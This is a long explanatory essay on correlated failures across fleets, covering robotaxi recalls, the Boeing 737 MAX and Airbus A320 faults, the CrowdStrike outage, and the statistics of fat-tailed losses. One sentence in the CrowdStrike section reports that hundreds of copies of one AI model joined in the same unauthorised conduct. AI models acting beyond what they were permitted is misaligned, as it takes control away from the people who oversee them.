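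On the same day, Waymo filed another recall because of a single crash. On 8 May a robotaxi stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo began updating its software in mid-September and finished in early November, six months after the crash.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 after one of its cars drove into an active emergency because the software had failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

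| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Incidents behind the recall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Whole fleet | At least 25 | Most of the incidents in NHTSA's later inquiry came after the update |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Drove into flooded roads | Nearly 4,000 | At least 1 | Another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entered closed freeway work zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Closed-lane incidents in October and November |
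| Zoox, July 2026 | Failed to identify smoke | More than 100 | At least 1 | No recurrence reported |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Freeway service halted while Waymo works on a repair |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of a traffic officer | 4,488 | 1 | Update finished before the filing |

*Robotaxi recalls from December 2025 to November 2026. The list may be incomplete.*

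Waymo had about two months of incidents to learn from before the June recall, whereas Baidu's staff learned of the Wuhan fault when the cars had already stopped in traffic. But the extra time did not guarantee a successful repair, and Waymo's cars made the same kind of mistake again after the recalls over school buses, floods and work zones.

### Why stopping is safe for one car and dangerous for a hundred

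When a car's software cannot handle a situation, the car is usually safer stopped than moving. Engineers call the stable, stopped state it should reach a "minimal risk condition". Stopping generally works for one car, because drivers behind it see the hazard lights and go around, and somebody comes to move it. But this requires room on the road and a person free to help, and both run short when many cars stop together.

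Former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings estimates that clearing a stalled robotaxi takes about 20 minutes on average. A city with ten recovery crews could send one to a single stalled car immediately and clear the road in 20 minutes. If 100 cars stalled at once, each crew would have ten to clear, and the last cars would block their lanes for three hours and 20 minutes, even if the crews lost no time in the traffic jams the cars had caused.

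The San Francisco figures allow a rough estimate of the danger to emergency services. At least three of the nearly 1,600 stoppages obstructed emergency crews, or about one in 500. A single stoppage is therefore a minor risk, but 1,600 in one day make an obstruction very likely. The same number spread over a year might also obstruct about three crews, but dispatchers would have time to deal with each stoppage. In the blackout, they had to deal with them while emergency calls were surging and Waymo's hotline was overloaded.

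김 (2026) reports in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* that the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr drew a similar conclusion from Wuhan. A safe stop may be the correct response for one car, but dozens of cars stopping at once create a new hazard for the city's traffic. Companies and regulators that test cars one at a time will not find this problem, because each car can pass on its own.

Smith thinks the definition of a minimal risk condition is too loose. For four years he has argued that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set minimum requirements for it. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition. Such a car arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

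### Did the stop rule prevent something worse?

Supporters of the stop rule can point out that neither city reported a death. An industry insider told the Chinese outlet The Paper that the Wuhan cars had probably triggered a safety check and stopped as their designers intended, according to FintecDaily. In San Francisco, Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. The blackout also disrupted services with human operators, as regional and light rail both cut service and police had to direct traffic at junctions. On ordinary days, the cars still crash much less often than human drivers.

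Stopping a hundred cars in Wuhan was very probably better than letting them drive on without knowing what was around them, but probably worse than having them pull over if they still could. If the cars had lost only their link to the cloud, their own sensors and computers were still working, and they might have been able to leave the ring road or reach the kerb. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars were able to pull over and park when the company told them to. China's draft safety standard would require cars to manage a lost connection by themselves.

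The toll was also low partly because the robotaxis could still connect to Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut, though replies were slow. An earthquake could knock out both traffic signals and mobile networks while many more people needed ambulances. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail, and said that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, because stalled robotaxis become a citywide problem when there are many of them.

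None of these events was nearly as deadly as the fault in the worked example, which kills 20,000 people. So far, faults that affected many robotaxis at once have made them stop, while faults that sent robotaxis into work zones or floodwater have appeared in one or a few cars at a time. A fault would be far deadlier if it made thousands of cars drive dangerously at once, as a bad update to their braking software might.

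## What have shared faults done in aircraft and computers?

A software fault shared across the Boeing 737 MAX fleet steered aircraft toward the ground and contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

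### How the MAX came to rely on one sensor

The fault was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. Pilots could then switch to the new model with little extra training, which saved airlines money. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. When MCAS received a high reading, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

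Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. A single false reading could therefore start a dive, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The pilots could counter MCAS with a trim switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again (FAA, 2020). After several rounds, the stabiliser had moved so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

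The sensors are on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 damaged sensors on American aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used two sensors and pushed the nose down only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

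On the MAX, Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup, expecting them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

In March 2016 Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. On the day managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The pilots therefore also shared a weakness, because none of them could learn from the manual that MCAS existed.

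### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after it left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor, and nobody noticed before the flight. The sensor's false reading caused MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down more than 20 times. The repair error affected one aircraft, but any other MAX would have responded the same way to a similar false reading.

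On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give their pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but the order did not mention MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Satellite data and wreckage pointed to the same cause, and three days later the FAA became the last aviation authority to ground the MAX.

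This was a repeating fault, since the crashes happened 132 days apart and each required a separate bad sensor reading. People had time to learn from the first crash, but in that time Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, which brought the fleet at risk to 387.

### How the FAA estimated the danger

The FAA made its estimate on 3 December 2018 with a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Congress later asked for an outside review of the procedure, and the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the basic formula:

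fleet risk = expected occurrences of the fault × chance that an occurrence leads to an accident × severity.

The expected number of occurrences depends on the fault's rate and on exposure, meaning the number of aircraft, how much they fly and how many years of service they have left. The measure of severity depends on what the FAA wants to know. To forecast deaths, analysts multiply the number of people exposed by the injury ratio, which is the share of them likely to die.

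For the MAX, the FAA assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and that the fleet would last about 30 years. It assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft (an injury ratio of 1.05). From these assumptions, it estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That is about 190 deaths per crash.

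These figures imply that the FAA expected MCAS to misfire roughly once every 94 aircraft-years. If one activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes require about 1,540 activations (15.4 / 0.01), spread over 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years).

The same arithmetic gives a much lower risk of a crash in the short run. The rate of fifteen crashes in 30 years, or one every two years, assumes a fleet of 4,800. In the 132 days between the two crashes, an average of about 310 aircraft were in service. They would have had about 1.2 false activations and 0.012 crashes, so the chance of a second crash was about 1 in 80. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019. For about 400 aircraft flying from December until then, the chance of a crash would have been between 2% and 3%.

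All of this depends on the assumption about pilots. At a hearing in December 2019, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that three crews were known to have faced the fault and only one had recovered. The crew that recovered had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The effect of changing this one number is large:

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes between 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 |
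|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.12 |
| 2 in 3 (the three known cases) | About 1,030 | 0.8 |

*Rough calculations from the FAA's published assumptions, with everything else held constant.*

Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and two of them happened before the FAA's order to pilots. The order did not prevent the Ethiopian crash. The model's estimate of 1.2 activations is close to the one known to have occurred between the crashes, so the FAA may have been roughly right about how often the fault would appear but badly misjudged what would happen when it did.

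### Why the MAX kept flying

The FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS long before the fleet reached 4,800 aircraft, so it did not treat the estimate as a forecast. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, said the analysis helped determine how quickly the agency should require the repair, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's. The FAA also said it had used the estimate to validate its November order, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

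The FAA's rules set no numerical threshold for grounding a fleet, a decision only the administrator can make. A TARAM result above 0.02 requires at least an order to correct the problem, and the MAX's result was 770 times that. The National Academies endorsed the administrator's discretion over groundings, but added that the administrator and senior staff must therefore see and understand the results of important analyses.

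It is not clear that they did in this case. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the MAX analysis. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". He defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by saying that "pilots are part of the system".

Dickson also defended the FAA by saying that it had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He said this at the December 2019 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The final accident report did take a year. But in a later written answer, he said that after the crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a design change when it issued the November order.

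DeFazio said he knew of no other certified airliner with such an estimate. It was far above aviation's usual limit of about one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. The FAA's best argument is that the expected repair was only months away. That argument would have been reasonable if the one-in-100 figure had been reliable, but the FAA was counting on pilots to manage a fault that a trained crew had just failed to handle.

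Such figures can be little more than informed guesses. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that, for a different analysis, he had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would mishandle a failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100. The National Academies recommended that the FAA show how its results change with such inputs. The Academies could not examine the MAX estimate in detail because the FAA declined to discuss it.

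The Transportation Department's inspector general also recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

Four weeks after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told pilots that the repair might take about six weeks, but the FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to pull up.

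### The Airbus recall of November 2025

Airbus and its regulator responded very differently to a fault in the A320 family, the MAX's main competitor. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew landed in Tampa. At least 15 people went to hospital, but nobody died.

On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. High-energy particles can change a stored 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory, and the aircraft's software is supposed to detect or tolerate such errors. Airbus traced the vulnerability to a recent version of the software in the elevator and aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet, needed a repair.

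The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order that day requiring airlines to fix each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again. Most aircraft only needed the previous software reinstalled, which took two or three hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

The recall came 29 days after the incident, while the FAA took 135 days after the Lion Air crash to ground the MAX. Airbus looks better in this comparison, but it also had the easier problem. The JetBlue aircraft had landed, so investigators could examine its computers and interview its pilots. Airbus also had an earlier version of the software that had been in service for years, whereas Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS on the MAX that it could safely restore.

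The cause was not certain, despite the quick recall. In its order, EASA called a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said solar activity had been unremarkable that day and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was responsible. A solar particle or a cosmic ray could have exposed the same weakness in the software.

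The source of the radiation affects how many aircraft could fail together. Cosmic rays arrive at a fairly steady rate and strike individual computers at random, so they would tend to cause separate incidents over months. A strong solar storm raises radiation along many flight routes for several hours, so a vulnerable fleet could have several failures on the same day.

Airbus and EASA accepted that the recall would cause major disruption in order to avoid a possible danger. It fell on one of the busiest travel weekends of the year in the United States, and the Colombian airline Avianca said that more than 70% of its fleet was affected. Airlines could limit the disruption because they chose when to take each aircraft out of service. They could also use their ordinary maintenance staff, since every aircraft was safely on the ground when its repair began.

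### CrowdStrike's faulty file

On 19 July 2024, a file sent out by the American security company CrowdStrike crashed eight and a half million Windows computers around the world. The file was for Falcon, a CrowdStrike program that watches computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files like this one to describe new threats.

According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the file contained rules that compared 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity with patterns typical of attackers, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it should not have used. An ordinary program that does this usually closes, and the computer keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error stopped Windows itself.

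The mismatch had been in Falcon since February. Earlier files had not exposed it because they accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never read that item. CrowdStrike's tests also accepted any value there and missed the mismatch. A separate program that checked new files was written on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items, so it approved the bad file.

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Falcon downloads such files automatically, and the company sent this one to all its customers at once instead of to a small group first. Many customers had set Falcon to delay installing new versions, but that setting did not apply to these files. Any Windows computer that ran a recent version of Falcon and was online during those 78 minutes could receive the file and crash.

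Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had failed. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, which were more likely than households to pay for CrowdStrike's protection. Failures in a random 1% of computers would have done much less damage. Organisations that had independently chosen a respected security product all depended on the same file.

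Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete the file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

If each of the 8.5 million affected computers had needed 15 minutes of somebody's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. The true figure may be lower, because some computers recovered after repeated restarts and Microsoft released a tool that sped up the work. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows customers' installations were running again.

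Hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres lost service, but no death has been firmly linked to the failure. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Copies of one AI model can also go wrong together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of such copies had joined in the same unauthorised conduct that July.

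### Flying became safer anyway

Despite such faults, fatal accidents have become much rarer as aircraft have become more automated. In its accident statistics, Airbus sorts passenger jets into four generations, from the first jets of the 1950s to aircraft whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Over their service lives, the first generation had roughly three fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth has had roughly 0.1.

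Automation does not explain all of the improvement in safety. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same decades, and aircraft gained alarms that warn of high ground and other traffic. Newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines under stricter regulators. Still, the figures show that shared software in aircraft computers has not prevented a very large fall in the accident rate.

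The MAX went against this trend. When it was grounded, it had had about two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for its predecessor, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The MAX figure comes from industry officials using unofficial data. If it is right, one design fault made a new aircraft about 20 times as dangerous as the model it replaced, and nearly as dangerous as the first jets.

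Bad luck is unlikely to explain the two 737 MAX crashes. A fleet as safe as the earlier 737 would have about a 1-in-200 chance of two or more fatal crashes in its first million flights. That calculation treats crashes as independent, although these two shared a cause.

US accident figures did not reflect the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. In May 2019, two months after the grounding, the FAA told Congress that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997. FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) also reported that American airlines had had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over the previous ten years. These statements could both be true even though American airlines had been flying aircraft with a serious fault until March, because the two crashes had happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

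## How can a low average hide a catastrophe?

The safety record of the American airlines that flew the 737 MAX was accurate. But an average over a few years includes only the losses of those years, so it will usually miss a once-in-a-century loss. How much it misses depends on how often units fail together and how large the largest losses can be.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

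Let N be the number of cars in a fleet and p the chance that any one of them fails on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np, whether the cars fail independently or together, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Correlation affects only the spread of the daily count around its mean. If r is the correlation between any two cars, the variance of the count is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

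Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a rough measure of how far a day's count tends to be from the mean. For independent cars r is zero, so the term in square brackets equals 1 and the variance is Np(1 − p). *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) gives the same formula in a slightly different form. The paper discusses loans that default together and storage computers that fail together, but the algebra is the same for cars.

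If each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, the mean is 10 failures a day. If the cars fail independently, the standard deviation is 3.2, and about 98% of days have between 3 and 17 failures. If the failures of any two cars have a correlation of 0.01, the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 32.

Even a correlation (r) of 0.01 means that once one car has failed, the chance that any other given car fails on the same day is p + r(1 − p), or about 1.1%, eleven times the usual chance (p) of 0.1%. Each car adds its own variance to the total, and each pair of cars adds a little more if the two tend to fail together. These small additions matter because a fleet of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs.

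The effect therefore grows with the fleet:

| Cars | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation, independent cars | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3,160 |

*Each car has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day.*

In a trial with 100 cars, the correlation makes little difference and would be very hard to detect. A company with a million cars could predict each day's failures to within a few per cent if the failures were independent. When they are correlated, the standard deviation for a fleet that size is still more than three times the mean, and adding cars will not reduce that ratio further.

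In a large fleet, good luck in one part cannot usefully offset bad luck in another. That would require a negative correlation, meaning that one car's failure made the others safer. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) includes a short proof that if every pair of N units has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1). For 10,000 cars, that limit is about −0.0001, while positive correlation can be as high as 1.

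An engineer who knows r still can't know how bad the worst day could be, because very different fleets can have the same r. Hisakado and colleagues analyse a beta-binomial model, in which all the cars share a chance of failing that varies from day to day, as it might with the weather. With the figures above, about 63% of days would have no failures and roughly one day in 40 would have more than 100. In another of their models, the fleet is nearly always in a good state, in which few cars fail, and very rarely in a bad one, in which almost all do. Suppose all the cars fail together on one day in 100,000, and on other days they fail independently, about ten a day. The mean is again 10 and the standard deviation again 32.

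One day in 100,000 is about once in 274 years. Until that day came, the daily counts would look just like those of a fleet with no correlation, and nobody could estimate r from them.

### The worked example over a typical decade

The fault in the worked example is missing from the record in the same way. The fleet's expected loss is 400 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 for human drivers. But in 99 years out of 100 there are only the 200 ordinary deaths, and in the remaining year the fault kills 20,000 more.

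The chance of ten years without the fault is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In a decade without the fault, the fleet causes 2,000 deaths where human drivers would have caused 10,000, but one fault raises the fleet's toll to 22,000. An analyst who averaged the toll over a typical decade would estimate the fleet's expected loss at 200 deaths a year, when it is actually 400.

The analyst makes that mistake only because the deaths come together. This correlation makes the expected loss much harder to see but doesn't change it. If the other 200 deaths a year came from separate crashes, the expected loss would still be 400, but the count would be close to 400 in the first year.

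The break-even probability is the yearly chance of the fault at which the fleet and the human drivers have equal expected losses. If q is that chance, then

200 + 20,000q = 1,000, so q = 800 / 20,000 = 4% a year.

Human drivers would therefore have the lower expected loss only if the fault were more than four times as likely as the 1% estimate. Even at 4% a year, a fleet would have a 66% chance of going a decade without the fault, so such a decade is weak evidence of whether the true probability is above or below 4%.

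The 4% break-even probability does not depend on the fleet's size as long as everything grows in proportion. If the fleet were ten times as large, the drivers it replaced would have caused 10,000 deaths, the fleet would cause 2,000 ordinary deaths, and the fault would put 200,000 people at risk, so the break-even probability would still be 4%. It depends much more on how many people the fault can kill than on how safe the fleet is on ordinary days. Halving the ordinary deaths from 200 to 100 would raise it only to 4.5%, while halving the number of people the fault could kill would raise it to 8%.

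A company may still have good reason to work on reducing ordinary deaths. Suppose its engineers could remove the fault by giving up a shared online service, and that this would cause 50 more ordinary deaths a year. Expected deaths would fall from 400 to 250 a year. But in 99 years out of 100, the company would record 250 deaths instead of 200, and its managers would have to explain the increase.

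If other people judge an operator only on past performance, the operator gains by moving risk out of ordinary years and into rare disasters. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, describe this incentive among bankers and corporate managers, who collect bonuses in good years and do not pay them back in bad ones. They propose that anyone who creates a risk for others should bear some of the damage. Liability for crashes partly does this for robotaxi companies, but it works less well for the largest faults, because 20,000 deaths could bankrupt a company long before it had paid for all of them.

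### When a few events carry most of the loss

The worked example has only one size of catastrophe. Real faults could kill five people, 500 or 50,000, so the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail, which means very large losses are likely enough to make up much of the expected loss.

The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest size, L, and an exponent, α (alpha). The chance that an event X is larger than some size x is

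P(X > x) = (L / x)^α, for any x of at least L.

Each doubling of x divides the chance by the same number, 2^α. In an illustration from *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by the former options trader Nassim Taleb, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million. The exponent there is 2, so each doubling divides the chance by four. Under a bell curve the chance falls far faster. The chance of an observation more than three standard deviations above the mean is about one in 740, and doubling the threshold to six divides that chance by more than a million, to about one in a billion.

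A lower exponent α means a fatter tail. The mean of a Pareto distribution is αL / (α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is finite only if α is greater than 2. Some works, such as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, use α + 1 as the exponent, so their thresholds are 2 and 3.

When losses have an infinite mean, the average of the losses recorded so far is still finite. But it never settles on a fixed value, because sooner or later a loss occurs that is large enough to change it substantially. The average of one set of records is therefore a poor guide to the next set.

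The Pareto distribution is best known for the "80/20 rule", under which the largest 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) gives the exponent at which the rule holds exactly as ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. More generally, the largest fraction F of events carries a share of the expected loss equal to

F^((α − 1)/α).

At an exponent of 1.16, the largest 1% of events account for about 53% of the expected loss, and the largest one in a million account for about 15%. Each time the size doubles, events become a little less than half as common, so each doubling adds nearly 90% as much expected loss as the one before it. An estimate that excludes events above a seemingly extreme size could therefore miss a large part of the total.

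Most samples from such a distribution have an average below the true mean. A sample of 100 events has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none from the largest 1%, and its average will then tend to be less than half the true mean. The few samples that include a giant event have averages above the true mean, sometimes far above it. These errors cancel over all possible samples, but an analyst has only one sample, and its average is probably too low. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives 92% as the share of single observations below the true mean for the 80/20 distribution. The share is about 90% at an exponent of exactly 1.16.

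More data would help, but only slowly. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), an average from an 80/20 distribution needs more than a billion times as many observations as one from a bell curve to be equally stable. Small changes in the exponent change this requirement enormously. For a related family of one-sided distributions, Taleb's book estimates that matching 30 observations from a bell curve would take 737 observations at an exponent of 1.5 and about 1.9 million at 1.25.

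Taleb instead estimates the exponent from all the events, large and small, and then calculates the mean from the formula. He calls the result the "shadow mean" because it can't be seen directly in the data. He and Pasquale Cirillo applied this method to war deaths and got means 3.3 to 3.8 times the average for the recorded wars, depending on the minimum size of war they included.

This method makes better use of the data than a plain average does, but it is unreliable when the exponent is close to 1. With 100 events and an estimate of 1.16, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.12. The mean is about 4.6 times L if the exponent is one standard error higher and about 24 times L if it is one standard error lower. The method also assumes that the largest events follow the same curve as the smaller ones, which is doubtful for a fleet because a scraped bumper and a faulty update have little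 in common.

Taleb's rule is never to compare a fat-tailed risk with a thin-tailed one. He objects to commentators who pointed out that only two Americans died of Ebola in 2016 and said people should worry more about everyday dangers. One Ebola case makes others more likely, whereas one person's drowning does not raise anyone else's chance of drowning. A low count one year is therefore a poorer guide to future deaths for Ebola than for drowning. The same objection applies to comparing last year's robotaxi deaths with last year's deaths among human drivers.

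The rule is a sound warning about past averages, but it goes too far as a ban on any comparison. If someone can put a limit on the loss from a rare fleet failure and a probability on the event, the expected losses from fleet failures and human error can be compared. The limit and the probability are hard to find.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the unknown tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used climate change to examine what happens to an expected value when nobody knows the shape of the distribution's tail. He argued that uncertainty about a distribution makes its tail fatter, and that this can matter more to a decision than anything in the middle of the distribution.

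Suppose a set of readings follows a bell curve. If an engineer knows the mean and standard deviation, the chance of a reading more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 32,000. If the engineer knows the mean but has to estimate the standard deviation from four past readings, the chance of a reading more than four estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 120. This is because those four readings may have been unusually close together, which would make the true spread wider than it looks. The same process generates the readings in both cases, so the extra risk comes entirely from not knowing the standard deviation.

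The same thing happens with the probability of a fault. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly chance of the fault in the worked example is either 0.1% or 10%, and considers the lower figure ten times as plausible. The average is (10 × 0.1% + 1 × 10%) / 11, which is exactly 1%, so the fleet's expected loss is still 400. But ten elevenths of the expected deaths from the fault come from the 10% figure, which the expert thinks unlikely. Finding out whether that figure is realistic would therefore improve the estimate a great deal, while more data on the 200 ordinary deaths would hardly improve it at all.

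Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is an extreme case of this argument. It assumes that the harm grows without limit as the world's consumption falls towards zero, and that the probability of such a collapse shrinks too slowly to offset the growing harm. The expected loss is then infinite, and a standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down because any finite cost would be worth paying to reduce the risk. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to put a very large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and the answer depended heavily on the value he chose.

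Weitzman's practical advice is easier to accept. An analyst with a known, thin-tailed distribution can ignore everything beyond some point and be confident that little is missing, but no such point exists when the tail is unknown and the damage has no known limit. Weitzman roughly estimated that if governments phased in remedies only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C.

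William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem needs very special assumptions. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted Weitzman's point about the choice of distribution but found that its conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he proposed a way to tell how much a tail matters.

Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that keeps houses away from an earthquake fault. An official works out the safe distance for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then repeats the calculation for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant to the decision. If it grows but settles at some value, the tail matters a good deal, but the official can still choose a distance. Nordhaus calls this "weak tail dominance". The dismal theorem describes only "strong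 tail dominance", in which the distance grows without limit and there is no best policy.

Nordhaus showed with a simple model that a fat tail alone does not produce strong dominance. The harm must also have no upper limit, and either the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk. He thought unlimited harm was unrealistic because it would oblige a society to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny risks of catastrophe when prevention is ruinously expensive. Any firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity also rules out strong dominance. For the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, he derived a limit of roughly 11 or 12 °C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice.

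He also looked at how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Large falls in output followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 4.2. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, though with a standard error of 0.75. Neither exponent seemed low enough for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. This evidence is reassuring only if future climate disasters resemble past wars and oil shocks, and Weitzman was concerned with events outside past experience.

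Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. The two men held fairly similar views on those ideas. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance, but he also thought that tail events can be extremely important and that analysts must take care to include them.

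Nordhaus makes the smaller point that a terrible outcome matters to a choice only if the choice affects it. In automation, for example, an earthquake that brings down a bridge will kill the people on it whether a person or a computer is driving, so those deaths don't help compare the two. The comparison should count only the additional deaths automation causes, such as those of patients whose ambulance cannot get past a line of stalled robotaxis.

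### Fleet losses have a ceiling

Nordhaus's objection is much stronger for driverless cars than for the climate, because a faulty fleet cannot kill more people than it can reach. Those people include passengers, pedestrians, people in other vehicles and patients waiting for blocked ambulances, but their number is finite. By Weitzman's technical definition, any distribution with an upper limit has a thin tail, so the expected number of deaths is finite and the dismal theorem cannot apply.

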